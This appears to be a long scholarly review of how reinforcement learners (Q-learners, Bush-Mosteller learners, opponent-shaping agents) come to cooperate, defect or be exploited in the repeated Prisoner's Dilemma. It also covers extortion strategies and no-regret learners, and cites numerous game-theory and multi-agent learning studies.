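Always defecting is stable at every γ because a player cannot influence a partner that always defects. Cooperating with that partner loses one point now and gains nothing later, so putting more weight on the future does not make cooperating the better choice.

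Tit-for-tat fails because a learner with γ = 0.9 does better against it by cooperating, even when its partner is about to defect. The learner therefore comes to cooperate in every situation and no longer plays tit-for-tat itself. Since it has stopped retaliating, its partner learns to exploit it.

The result differs when players learn about whole strategies. Geng and colleagues also simulated a population that chose among 100 strategies, each with one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. With b = 5 and c = 1, the most common strategy changed from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version of tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after the partner defects. The population later cycled among several strategies, but cooperation stayed close to 100%.

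Grim trigger is stable in theory but fragile in practice, because one exploratory defection ends cooperation permanently. Geng and colleagues found that it becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), Usui and Ueda found that once a learner defected against grim trigger, its opponent defected forever, leaving the learner no way to learn more about cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift did form an equilibrium at sufficiently large γ. Their players took turns learning, so each faced a fixed strategy while it learned. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) studies the harder case in which both learn at once.

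To play win-stay, lose-shift, a player must know its own last move as well as its partner's. A learner that sees only its partner's last move can always cooperate, always defect, copy that move or do the opposite, and no pair of such learners can sustain cooperation with any of these strategies.

More information can also reduce cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: how much information do we need?*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) put 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and gave each between one and twelve neighbours. A player's state was the number of neighbours who had just cooperated. With one neighbour, players cooperated almost only when they explored. Cooperation peaked at three neighbours and then declined, and with twelve neighbours players kept switching moves without settling on a policy. Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to too much information. But a player with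 more neighbours also has less influence on each payoff it receives, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Valuing the future can also support cooperation when partners change, if players know one another's reputations. Suppose players cooperate with partners of good reputation and defect against the rest, and a player sees its partner's reputation with probability q. Geng and colleagues found that this strategy is stable if γq is above c/b. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, a player who sees half of all reputations needs a γ above 2/3. Bush-Mosteller learners can cooperate without reputations because they do not look for a better reply to what others are doing.

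### Slow learning and a long view

These thresholds show when cooperation can last, but not whether learners will learn to cooperate. Zheng and colleagues review a 2023 study by Ding and colleagues that mapped the outcome for two Q-learners across a range of learning rates α and discount factors γ. The payoffs were T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, and players explored in 1% of rounds.

| Learning rate | Discount factor | Result |
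|---|---|---|
| small | large | high cooperation |
| small | small | moderate or low cooperation |
| large | any other combination that fails | full defection |

The last row covers the rest of the map, where players overwrite their experience too quickly for any cooperative pattern to last. Pairs that sustained high cooperation played win-stay, lose-shift. Near the border between high cooperation and full defection, one player often earned much more than the other.

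Cooperation is easier in this game than in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game. Here c = 0.2 and b = 1.2, so win-stay, lose-shift is stable once γ exceeds 0.2, compared with 1/2 in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception* (2024) tested two learners with three kinds of state and found high cooperation mostly at small α and large γ in all three. For one kind of state, it also varied c while keeping R at 1 and P at 0. Mutual cooperation was the only stable outcome at c = 0.1, and mutual defection was the only one at c = 0.4. Between those values, the outcome depended on the starting estimates. When scaled to the same R and P, the 4, 3, 1, 0 game has c = 0.5, so the same learners would presumably defect in it.

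Slow learning helps because it can keep one accidental defection from changing a player's strategy. Suppose two players in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game use win-stay, lose-shift with γ = 0.9. When both have just cooperated, each estimates the value of cooperating at 30 and of defecting at 29.2. Now one defects by accident. The other earns 0 and expects 28 from the next state, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 28 = 25.2. This is 4.8 below its estimate for cooperating, so that estimate falls by α × 4.8, where α is the learning rate. At α = 0.1 it drops to 29.52, and the player keeps cooperating. At α = 0.2 it drops to 29.04, below the estimate for defecting, and the player's strategy changes.

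A high learning rate helps two Bush-Mosteller learners cooperate, because they must learn fast to turn a chance run of mutual cooperation into a habit. Q-learners need a low rate, so that their estimates average over many rounds and a partner's occasional mistake does not outweigh the rest of their experience.

### Which outcome lasts longer

Learners that never stop exploring can move back and forth between cooperation and defection, so Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, asked how much time a pair of them spends in each. They were interested in pricing algorithms, which may need to keep exploring as markets change.

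A pair leaves an equilibrium when random errors push the estimate for one move past the estimate for the other. Meylahn and Schäfer reasoned that the equilibrium with the larger gap between these estimates should last longer, and they measured each equilibrium's gap in the state where it is smallest. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game with very rare exploration, the smallest gap is 2γ − 1 for win-stay, lose-shift and 1 for always defecting. Since γ is below 1, defection always has the larger gap. At γ = 0.9 the gaps are 0.8 and 1.

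| | 4, 3, 1, 0 game | Ding and colleagues' game |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift is stable | γ > 0.5 | γ > 0.2 |
| It has a larger gap than always defecting | at no γ below 1 | γ > 0.4 |

More exploration raises the second threshold. In Ding and colleagues' game, it rises from 0.4 to about 0.5 when players explore in 10% of rounds.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with runs of 200 million rounds. They scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and always forecasting defection scores at most 0.5. The score was about 0.95 for predicting whether mutual defection would take up most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the threshold, pairs spent many rounds with one player exploiting the other, and each player was the exploiter about equally often over a run. The rule therefore predicts where mutual defection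 stops taking up most rounds better than it predicts where full cooperation begins.

The test used only learning rates of 0.1 to 0.2, so it left out the slowest learners. It included values of γ only up to 0.85, because pairs with higher values often had not settled after 200 million rounds. The rule also ignores differences in the size of the random errors.

Those errors can help a pair escape defection, in a process that resembles stochastic collusion. Geng and colleagues started learners in mutual defection, with b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.999 and estimates updated after batches of 64 rounds, and the learners moved to win-stay, lose-shift. In a separate test with a Stag Hunt, smaller batches made the errors larger and the escape faster.

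Exploration can have a similar effect. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that store both value estimates and probabilities of choosing each move. Any defection ruined the players' environment, and both then earned nothing until it recovered, which took 20 rounds on average. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 40 and defecting about 16. But cooperating with a defector loses a point and doesn't prevent the ruin. With little exploration, only about half of the starting points led to cooperation. With a moderate amount, all of them did, because players who kept trying cooperation sometimes did so together. Too much exploration weakened both cooperation and defection.

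### Cooperation from too little exploration

Some of the cooperation in Ding and colleagues' map came from short-sighted learners, which the prospect of retaliation should hardly affect. Poor exploration may explain part of it. Geng and colleagues found that two stateless Q-learners that start with identical, optimistic estimates can spend most of their time cooperating, even though defecting always earns more than cooperating in their game.

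This happens because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the move it has just made. While both players cooperate, each occasionally defects, earns 4 and raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, both players switch to defection at about the same time. Each now earns 1 because its partner has also switched, but the update attributes the low payoff to the player's own defection. The estimate for defecting therefore falls quickly, and both go back to cooperating.

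Players can learn to cooperate when the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 42% in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game. They prefer cooperation about 97% of the time at ε = 0.1 and about 67% at ε = 0.4. The condition does not include the discount factor, so the effect does not depend on foresight. When ε is above the limit, players try both moves often enough to learn that defection gives a higher payoff.

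*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows what can happen when the two players are not identical. Its learners also had no state and chose moves by softmax with a temperature of 1. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the learning rate was 0.01. Earlier mathematical models, which assumed that players update both estimates in every round, predict that the pair settles at a cooperation probability of about 23% within a few hundred rounds, whatever the value of γ.

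The learners did end up near 23% at γ = 0, but not at γ = 0.8. In one run at γ = 0.8, players who began with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 seemed to settle into mutual cooperation for about two million rounds. Cooperation then collapsed, and the players eventually began to oscillate indefinitely. If the run had stopped after a million rounds, cooperation would have looked stable.

The delay occurs because the players hardly ever defect, so their estimate for defecting stays far too low. While both players cooperate, the estimate for cooperating climbs toward 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, and defecting would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. If the estimate for defecting is 14 points below the estimate for cooperating, the players defect under softmax only about once in 1.2 million rounds. Satisfied Bush-Mosteller learners also keep cooperating because they have stopped trying defection, but the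 Q-learners eventually correct their mistake.

The oscillation has a similar cause. Suppose one player defects almost all the time, while the other cooperates in about 27% of rounds. The first player's estimate of the value of cooperating is too low, but it rises slowly with each rare attempt. As that player cooperates more, defection becomes more profitable for the other, whose cooperation drops to almost zero. The first player's payoffs then fall, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

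Raising the discount factor γ leaves the equilibrium at 23% but makes it unstable once γ exceeds about 0.75. Without a state, a larger γ only adds the same future value to both moves, which in these learners delays the correction of outdated estimates.

### What a cooperation rate measures

Garrido-Merchán argues from the folk theorem that a reported cooperation rate reflects memory and discount factor at least as much as the learning rule. Memory determines which strategies a player can use, and the discount factor determines whether a threatened punishment is worth avoiding. A source of random numbers that both players can see also matters, because it lets them coordinate, for example on whose turn it is to earn more.

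A fair comparison of two learning rules has to give both the same memory, discount factor γ and access to shared random numbers. Suppose that, in a game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one rule learns to defect at γ = 0.4 and another learns to cooperate at γ = 0.6. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game only if γ is at least 1/2, so the different results may be due to the discount factors and not the learning rules.

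The results above support this argument. Cooperation also depends on the learning rate in Ding and colleagues' map, on exploration in Geng and colleagues' analysis, and on starting estimates and the length of the run in Goll and colleagues' simulations. But the learning rule has its own effect, since two Bush-Mosteller learners can come to cooperate without memory of past moves or a discount factor. The folk theorem does not rule this out, because it describes players who choose best replies, and Bush-Mosteller learners do not.

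### Learners that care about the partner's payoff

Apart from their mistakes, all the Q-learners discussed so far try to maximise their own payoffs. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy and colleagues examined whether such learners would survive competition with learners that have different goals. Two selfish learners often reach an outcome that is bad for both. McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish learning is evolutionarily unstable in most of the classic two-player repeated games. If selection acts on long-run payoffs, it favours learning rules that give some weight to the other player's interests.

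A learner that cares about others can gain this advantage because it changes what its partner learns. To spread among selfish learners, a new type must earn more against them than they earn against one another. A learner that seeks good and fair outcomes for both can do this by adopting strategies under which a selfish partner does best by cooperating. Unconditional kindness would fail because a selfish partner would learn to exploit it. McAvoy and colleagues also found, in data from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, that selfish learning could not fully explain what people did when fairness conflicted with their own payoffs.

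Learners that care about others' payoffs still need to learn slowly and value the future in order to cooperate. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where players with reputable neighbours gave more weight to the average payoff in their neighbourhood and less to their own. Cooperation emerged only at small learning rates and large discount factors. When the temptation to defect was fairly strong, cooperation first collapsed and took about 100,000 rounds to recover. Beyond a critical temptation, it never recovered.

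### Learners that anticipate the partner's learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner as part of the surroundings, even though the partner responds to the learner's actions. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy, known as LOLA, for gradient learners, which repeatedly adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their payoffs fastest.

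Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' strategies and V₁ for the first player's expected payoff. An ordinary gradient learner looks for changes in θ₁ that raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA learner looks for changes that raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that it expects its partner to take next. That step depends on θ₁. If the first player becomes more likely to retaliate, the partner's payoff from defecting falls, and its next step is toward cooperation. Retaliation can thus be worth learning even before it has changed the partner's behaviour.

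Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Two ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.98 per round, so they defected almost all the time. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and often played something close to tit-for-tat. But LOLA anticipates only about one of the partner's learning steps, and it assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner whose payoffs and learning rule are known or can be estimated.

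Lu and colleagues (2022) removed some of these requirements in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their learner treats each complete repeated game as one move in a larger game, and discovers by trial and error how the partner's strategy changes from one game to the next. Copies of this learner cooperated with one another, but it learned to extort ordinary learners.

Garrido-Merchán describes Press and Dyson's 2012 result that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed relation between its own average payoff and its partner's. Extortion strategies come from this result. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, one such strategy cooperates with probability 0.6 after the partner cooperated and never cooperates after the partner defected. This guarantees that the player's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does.

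Against this strategy, a partner that always defects earns 1, and one that always cooperates earns 1.8 while the extorter earns 3.4. The partner therefore does best by cooperating in every round, and a learner that pursues its own payoff can be led to do so. Two extorters playing each other both end up with 1, because each stops cooperating once the other defects.

Learners that anticipate each other have a reason to move beyond extortion. In *Multi-agent Cooperation through Learning-aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans and colleagues (2024) trained such learners against a mixture of ordinary learners and learners like themselves. Training against ordinary learners taught them to extort. When two of these extorters met, each could gain by shaping the other's learning toward cooperation, and they came to cooperate. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque and colleagues (2024) reached cooperation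 with a simpler rule that makes a player more likely to choose actions that benefit its partner when their past interaction has gone well. They also proved that earlier methods of shaping a partner's learning do the same thing implicitly.

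## A Bush-Mosteller learner against a partner that plans ahead

A partner that plans ahead can treat a Bush-Mosteller learner as part of its environment, as a Q-learner can treat tit-for-tat. If the partner knows the learner's aspiration level and learning rate, it can calculate the learner's probability of cooperating, p, from their past moves, and then work out which of its own moves will push p where it wants.

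In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, the partner's payoff in any round is 1, plus 3 if the learner cooperates, minus 1 if the partner itself cooperates. The partner therefore gains a point by defecting now, but it earns more in later rounds if p stays high.

### A partner that always defects

Against a partner that defects in every round, a slow learner with an aspiration level of 2 keeps cooperating with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.414, as calculated earlier. It earns about 0.59 per round, while the defector earns about 1 + 3 × 0.414 = 2.24. Faster learning hardly helps. At a learning rate l of 0.5, the probability swings widely from round to round, but its average is still about 0.40.

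A higher aspiration level A makes the exploitation worse. For any A above 1, the average change in p is zero when (1 − p)/p = √(A/(A − 1)). The learner cooperates in 29% of rounds at A = 1.2 and in 45% at A = 2.9. At a higher aspiration, a payoff of 1 is almost as disappointing as a payoff of 0, so the learner keeps abandoning defection, the better of its two moves.

### Steering the learner into cooperation

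Mutual cooperation would give the partner 3, more than the 2.24 it gets from constant defection, but cooperating unconditionally is a poor way to achieve it. If the partner always cooperates, the learner earns 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, and the 4 reinforces defection twice as strongly as the 3 reinforces cooperation. A slow learner drifts toward always defecting, which leaves the partner with 0.

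The partner does better by matching the learner's more likely move. When p is below one half, defecting gives the better average change in p, because the learner will probably defect too and be disappointed by the result. Above one half, cooperating is better because it rewards the learner's probable cooperation. A rough calculation suggests that with this policy at l = 0.5, lasting mutual cooperation begins after about 40 rounds, compared with about 200 for two learners.

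The policy still depends on a lucky run, because both of the partner's moves lower p on average once p is above 0.41. No plan can therefore push a slow learner steadily past that point. At l = 1/16, a lucky run would take far longer to occur than any experiment lasts, and until it does, the partner can do no better than always defect.

A partner may also be tempted to exploit a learner that has settled into cooperation. At l = 0.5, a single defection cuts p from almost 1 to 0.5, so defecting beats the steady payoff of 3 for only one round. At l = 1/16, p falls so gradually that the defector expects more than 3 per round for eight rounds. Cooperating forever is better than defecting forever if the weight w that the partner gives to the next round is above about 0.61 at l = 0.5 and above about 0.93 at l = 1/16, compared with 1/3 against grim trigger. A slow learner retaliates so weakly that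 only a very patient partner should keep cooperating with it.

### When exploitation becomes permanent

The learner's response to earning 0 limits the exploitation: when that payoff is below its aspiration level, it becomes less likely to cooperate again. If the aspiration level is between 0 and 1, the payoff of 1 from mutual defection is above it and reinforces defection. Against a constant defector, the learner therefore settles on defecting, and both players earn 1.

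If the aspiration level is below 0, every payoff in the game reinforces the action that produced it. At A = −1, a payoff of 0 gives a stimulus of 0.2, so each round of exploitation makes the learner more likely to cooperate. Suppose such a learner has come to cooperate with probability 0.999 and its partner then switches to permanent defection. The learner has a 99% chance of never defecting again at l = 0.5, and a 92% chance at l = 1/16. As long as it keeps cooperating, the partner earns 4 in every round and the learner earns 0.

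The danger is greatest for a learner with an established habit. A learner that starts at p = 0.5 usually moves toward defection, because defecting is rewarded more, as in the replicator equation. Habituation can't create the danger by itself, since an aspiration level that follows payoffs never falls below the lowest payoff received.

This matters for the fits to human behaviour, because Horita and colleagues estimated an aspiration level for their students that was below every payoff in the game. Taken literally, their model implies that a patient exploiter could train people to accept the worst outcome indefinitely. That is hard to believe, because people in the repeated-game data that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder collected cooperated only 31% of the time after being exploited.

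### Teaching a learner to cooperate

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a teacher playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with a student that learned from its payoffs. The teacher tried to make the student cooperate as often as possible, regardless of the teacher's own payoff. One student was a stateless Q-learner that chose its moves by softmax.

The teacher then faces an ordinary decision problem in which the state is the student's pair of estimates, one for each move. Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the possible pairs into about 40,000 states and solved for an approximately optimal policy. Under this policy, the student cooperated nearly all the time when its choices were not too random. Tit-for-tat, which uses no model of the student, gave disappointing results, as did a milder version that defects only after two defections in a row. Similarly,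 a slow Bush-Mosteller learner cooperates with tit-for-tat in only 37% of rounds until a lucky run begins.

With a student that remembered the last round and discounted the future by 0.9, tit-for-tat brought cooperation close to 100% as long as the student explored enough, because the later punishment now counted against the defection that caused it. Brafman and Tennenholtz derived a rough test of when tit-for-tat works by comparing the student's two-round payoffs from cooperating and defecting while it still chooses at random. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, cooperating yields 6γ − 2 more than defecting, which is positive when the discount factor γ is above the familiar threshold of 1/3. In their simulations, tit-for-tat almost always failed when this difference was negative, but it also failed when the difference was small and positive.

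Foresight therefore makes a learner easier to teach by simple reciprocity but harder to model exactly. Brafman and Tennenholtz estimated that the teacher's problem would require about 10¹⁸ states for a learner with four states. At the same resolution, it would require about 200 for a Bush-Mosteller learner, whose state is a single number.

They also showed how a teacher can benefit from a student's slow learning. In a game of Chicken, two agents push a block, and each would rather let the other do the hard work. The teacher slacked for a chosen number of rounds, until the student had learned to push hard, and then pushed hard too. With a learning rate of only 0.001, the student kept pushing hard for a long time after slacking had become the better reply. The teacher used this delay to get more work from both agents, but a selfish partner could use it to benefit only itself.

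### Nudging Bush-Mosteller players

In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, a trained agent played a 25-round public goods game with three Bush-Mosteller learners. In each round, every player had one token and chose what fraction to contribute, and the group split 1.6 times the total contribution equally. The learners had a fixed aspiration level of 1, the payoff when nobody contributes. The agent's reward depended on the learners' contributions, not on its own payoff.

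After training, the agent contributed heavily in about the first seven rounds and then cut back. The learners' contributions began to climb around round 10 and kept climbing after the agent cut back. Total contributions were 8.2% or 8.9% higher than in groups of four learners, depending on which of two reward formulas the agent had trained on.

The learners' payoffs help explain why the effect is modest. A learner that contributes x while the others contribute G in total earns 1 + 0.4G − 0.6x, so it is satisfied if G is more than 1.5 times x. If the agent gives its whole token and nobody else gives anything, a learner that gave less than two thirds of its token is satisfied. In this version of the rule, satisfaction raises the contributions of a learner that gave at least 0.4 but lowers those of a learner that gave less, so the agent's generosity encourages free riders as well as contributors.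 Even with the agent present, some learners' contributions fell toward zero.

The agent had no incentive to exploit anyone, yet it learned to give early and then leave the giving to the others. Meulemans and colleagues found a similar but harsher sequence in learning-aware agents trained to maximise their own payoffs against ordinary learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These agents defected little at the start of a long interaction, then exploited the resulting cooperation toward its end.

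### Extortion needs a learner that seeks improvement

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) describes Press and Dyson's extortion strategies as tools for manipulating any co-player that can learn and adapt. The proof behind this idea, in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021), assumes a player that remembers the last round and changes its strategy only when the change raises its long-run payoff. Against a fixed opponent from a broad class that includes extortioners, every sequence of such changes leads the player to unconditional cooperation. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, this holds for any discount factor above 1/3.

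The result depends on the payoffs. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) shows that a strategy can limit which payoffs are possible without guaranteeing where a selfish co-player will end up, because the co-player can get stuck at a strategy that no small change improves. Chen and Zinger had shown that this cannot happen against extortion and related strategies when S + T lies between 2P and 2R, as it does here.

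Learners that keep a value for each state behave much as the theory predicts. In *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hao, Li and Zhou (2018) tested fixed control strategies against a learner that resembled Q-learning but maximised its average payoff. One strategy kept the controller ahead for a long time before the pair converged to mutual cooperation. Under a tougher strategy, each increase in the learner's payoff raised the controller's payoff by a larger amount.

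Extortion works badly on a Bush-Mosteller learner because the learner does not look for improvements. The extortioner described earlier cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperated and never after its partner defected. The table compares it with other partners of a slow learner with an aspiration level of 2, before any lucky run.

| Partner | Learner cooperates | Partner earns | Learner earns |
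|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 41% | 2.24 | 0.59 |
| Extortioner | 39% | 1.93 | 1.31 |
| Tit-for-tat | 37% | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Always cooperates | falls toward 0% | toward 0 | toward 4 |

The extortioner still gets three times the learner's surplus over 1, but it earns less than a simple defector. It also gives up the chance of lasting cooperation, because a learner that cooperated every time would earn 0 in 40% of rounds, and each of those rounds would make it less likely to cooperate.

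People are easier to extort than a Bush-Mosteller learner. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer strategies. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew their opponent was a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and more than half the extortioners finished above the payoff for mutual cooperation. These subjects apparently worked out what earned the most over many rounds, which a Bush-Mosteller learner can't do because it judges one payoff at a time.

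A player can defend itself against an extortioner by refusing to adapt. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) shows that a fixed player with an "unbending" strategy can lead an adapting extortioner toward fairness. Win-stay, lose-shift is one such strategy, and very fast Bush-Mosteller learners come close to it. But win-stay, lose-shift can outperform an extortioner only if T + S is less than 2P, and in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game T + S is 4 and 2P is 2.

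### Learners that are hard to exploit

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much a planner can gain against a no-regret learner, which in hindsight could not have done noticeably better by playing any single action throughout. It compares the planner's payoff with the Stackelberg value, the most the planner could earn by announcing a strategy and letting the learner choose its best reply. If the learner has only two actions, the planner can't earn more than this in the long run. If the learner has three or more actions and favours whichever has the best record, the planner sometimes can.

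In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game the Stackelberg value is 1, because the best reply to any announced strategy is to defect. Each time a no-regret learner cooperates, it earns exactly one point less than it would have by defecting, so it must almost stop cooperating, and no plan earns its partner much more than 1. By this standard the Bush-Mosteller learner is badly exploitable, since a constant defector earns 2.24 against it. But regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed, so it leaves out any retaliation or reward that the learner's own moves cause. The no-regret guarantee protects a learner from exploitation, but it also keeps the learner from ever sharing the payoff of 3 with a patient partner.

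Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, measure how much a planner gains by building up false expectations and then switching, as a pool shark does by losing early games. Their learners respond to how often the planner has taken each action. If one of the learner's actions is always best, the planner gains nothing from deception, because the learner takes that action whatever it has seen. A Bush-Mosteller learner lacks this protection in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it may never settle on defection, the action that is always best. It is also easy to plan against. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating the best plan against a common type of learner is computationally intractable in general, but the difficulty comes from games with many actions, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two.

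A small change to the rule would remove most of the exploitation while keeping cooperation possible. McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games*, study players that adjust their probability of cooperating, p, according to the partner's last move, ignoring their own move and payoff. Suppose p moves a tenth of the way to 1 whenever the partner cooperates and a tenth of the way to 0 whenever it defects. Against a constant defector, p shrinks toward zero and the defector's payoff falls toward 1. Over a long game, the learner cooperates about as often as its partner does. If that share is q, the partner earns 1 + 3q − q = 1 + 2q, so even a selfish partner does best by cooperating in every round. Unlike the Bush-Mosteller rule, this one requires the player to see its partner's move.

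## The case against the rule, premise by premise

The objection that the Bush-Mosteller rule cannot connect an action with its later consequences is an argument with four steps:

1. The rule credits each payoff only to the action the learner has just taken.
2. In a repeated dilemma, the cost of defecting comes in later rounds.
3. Learners that assign credit over time therefore cooperate more.
4. Experiments show the gap.

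The argument fits a slow learner's play against tit-for-tat well, since the learner earns about 1.73 per round when it could earn 3. In other cases, every step needs qualification. The most direct evidence for a gap comes from one simulation study.

### What counts as an action

Most studies apply the rule to single moves. Tanabe and Masuda, for example, update the learner's probability of cooperating from the result of one round. They chose the rule as a compromise between simplicity, biological plausibility and the chance of mutual cooperation. The same formulas also work with a longer unit of behaviour. A learner could repeat one move for a block of rounds, then update its probability of cooperating from the block's average payoff.

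The next table gives that average against tit-for-tat in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game. The average depends on the learner's move in the previous block, because tit-for-tat copies that move in the first round of the new block.

| Rounds in a block | Cooperate after cooperating | Cooperate after defecting | Defect after cooperating | Defect after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
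| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1 |

With an aspiration level of 2 and blocks of four or more rounds, the learner's payoff is always above its aspiration level when it cooperates and below it when it defects, so its probability of cooperating rises after every block. At a learning rate of 1/16, that probability climbs from 0.37 to 0.9 in about 80 blocks of four, or roughly 330 rounds. The ordinary learner would need an extraordinary run of luck to reach 0.9 at the same learning rate. The block learner does this without a state or a discount factor.

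Pooling payoffs in this way works only if the block is long enough for the partner's response to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting, which takes more than six rounds at an aspiration level of 2.5. A modeller who picks the block length therefore does part of the credit assignment for the learner.

Pooling also doesn't help two learners whose blocks start together. Neither changes its move within a block, so the average payoff is the same as the payoff from a single round. The pair follows the same dynamics four times more slowly and still lingers near a cooperation probability of 0.37. Pooling helped against tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat responds before the block ends.

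The unit can also be a whole strategy, such as tit-for-tat in Erev and Roth's model. People can learn at this level. In Romero and Rosokha's (2017) experiment in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, subjects designed complete strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and these strategies then determined their moves. Subjects could revise their strategies during a game. Cooperative strategies emerged over time when revisions were free, but not when revisions cost money.

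The interface required these subjects to think in strategies, so the experiment does not show that people do so unprompted. Models of learning about the opening move alone predicted cooperation in new experiments better than models of learning about whole strategies, which suggests that people may not learn about whole strategies. The rule can assign credit to longer units, but the evidence that people use whole strategies as those units is mixed.

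### When defection costs something later

How much a player later loses by defecting depends on its partner. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, a player loses three points whenever its partner defects instead of cooperating. The next table shows the expected loss in the round after a single defection. The Bush-Mosteller partners have an aspiration level of 2 and had settled into cooperation before the defection.

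| Partner | Chance that the defection makes it defect next | Expected loss in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| A new partner every round | 0% | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 0% | 0 |
| Bush-Mosteller, learning rate 1/16 | 6% | 0.19 |
| Bush-Mosteller, learning rate 1/2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a third of defections | 67% | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 3 |

Defecting gains one point in that round. A learner therefore loses nothing by ignoring later payoffs when partners change every round, unless new partners know its reputation. Against a slow-learning Bush-Mosteller partner, the loss in the next round is less than a fifth of the gain, though the partner stays slightly less likely to cooperate for many rounds.

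The link between defecting and being punished is also weaker when players cannot see moves clearly. Garrido-Merchán points out that players who observe only a noisy signal must sometimes punish an innocent partner. Cooperators then receive some of the punishment meant for defectors, so a learner learns less reliably from being punished.

Lasting partnerships can help cooperation even without foresight, as they did for Bush-Mosteller players on Ezaki and Masuda's fixed ring. But a partner can also respond to defection by leaving. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined pairs of learning agents that could cut and restore their connection. This option led to cooperation, especially when one agent had a built-in tendency to cooperate unconditionally or play tit-for-tat, but not when both agents learned from scratch.

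### From foresight to cooperation

A learner that correctly traces later losses to its earlier actions does not necessarily cooperate. Two Q-learners playing each other can settle into mutual defection at any discount factor, and a planner can use its foresight to exploit a slow Bush-Mosteller learner.

Studies that vary the discount factor γ within one algorithm test the effect of foresight more directly than comparisons between algorithms do. Zhao and colleagues found that cooperation among players who considered reputation rose markedly with γ. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), which mixed payoff and reputation differently, the benefit of reputation grew with γ over most of the range. It disappeared at very large γ, because distant returns then counted almost as much as immediate ones and cooperators lost their local advantage at the edges of their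 clusters.

Value learners can reach full cooperation when they choose both their moves and their partners. Fan et al. (2025) showed this in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* with Sarsa learners, which resemble Q-learners but update from the move they actually make next instead of the best available one. Without hand-written rules for choosing partners, the learners acquired both tit-for-tat and a policy of dropping defectors and keeping cooperators. Their success depended critically on how fast they changed moves relative to partners. The study does not settle whether learners without foresight could do the same, which a comparison with the Bush-Mosteller rule should test.

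### Bush-Mosteller players who choose their partners

Hsuan-Wei Lee, Szu-Ping Chen and Feng Shi had already given Bush-Mosteller players some control over whom they played in *Enhancing cooperation in dynamic networks through reinforcement-learning-based rewiring strategies*. The players met neighbours in repeated two-player Prisoner's Dilemmas, and each used its payoffs to update its probability of cooperating and to decide which connections to change.

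Letting players rewire in this way raised both cooperation and average payoffs. Players who prioritised changing connections over changing their own behaviour formed more stable cooperative structures. Cooperation was also higher among players who reacted strongly to payoffs and had a well-chosen aspiration level. The Bush-Mosteller rule could therefore support cooperation on a changing network without estimating the future, but its success depended on its settings.

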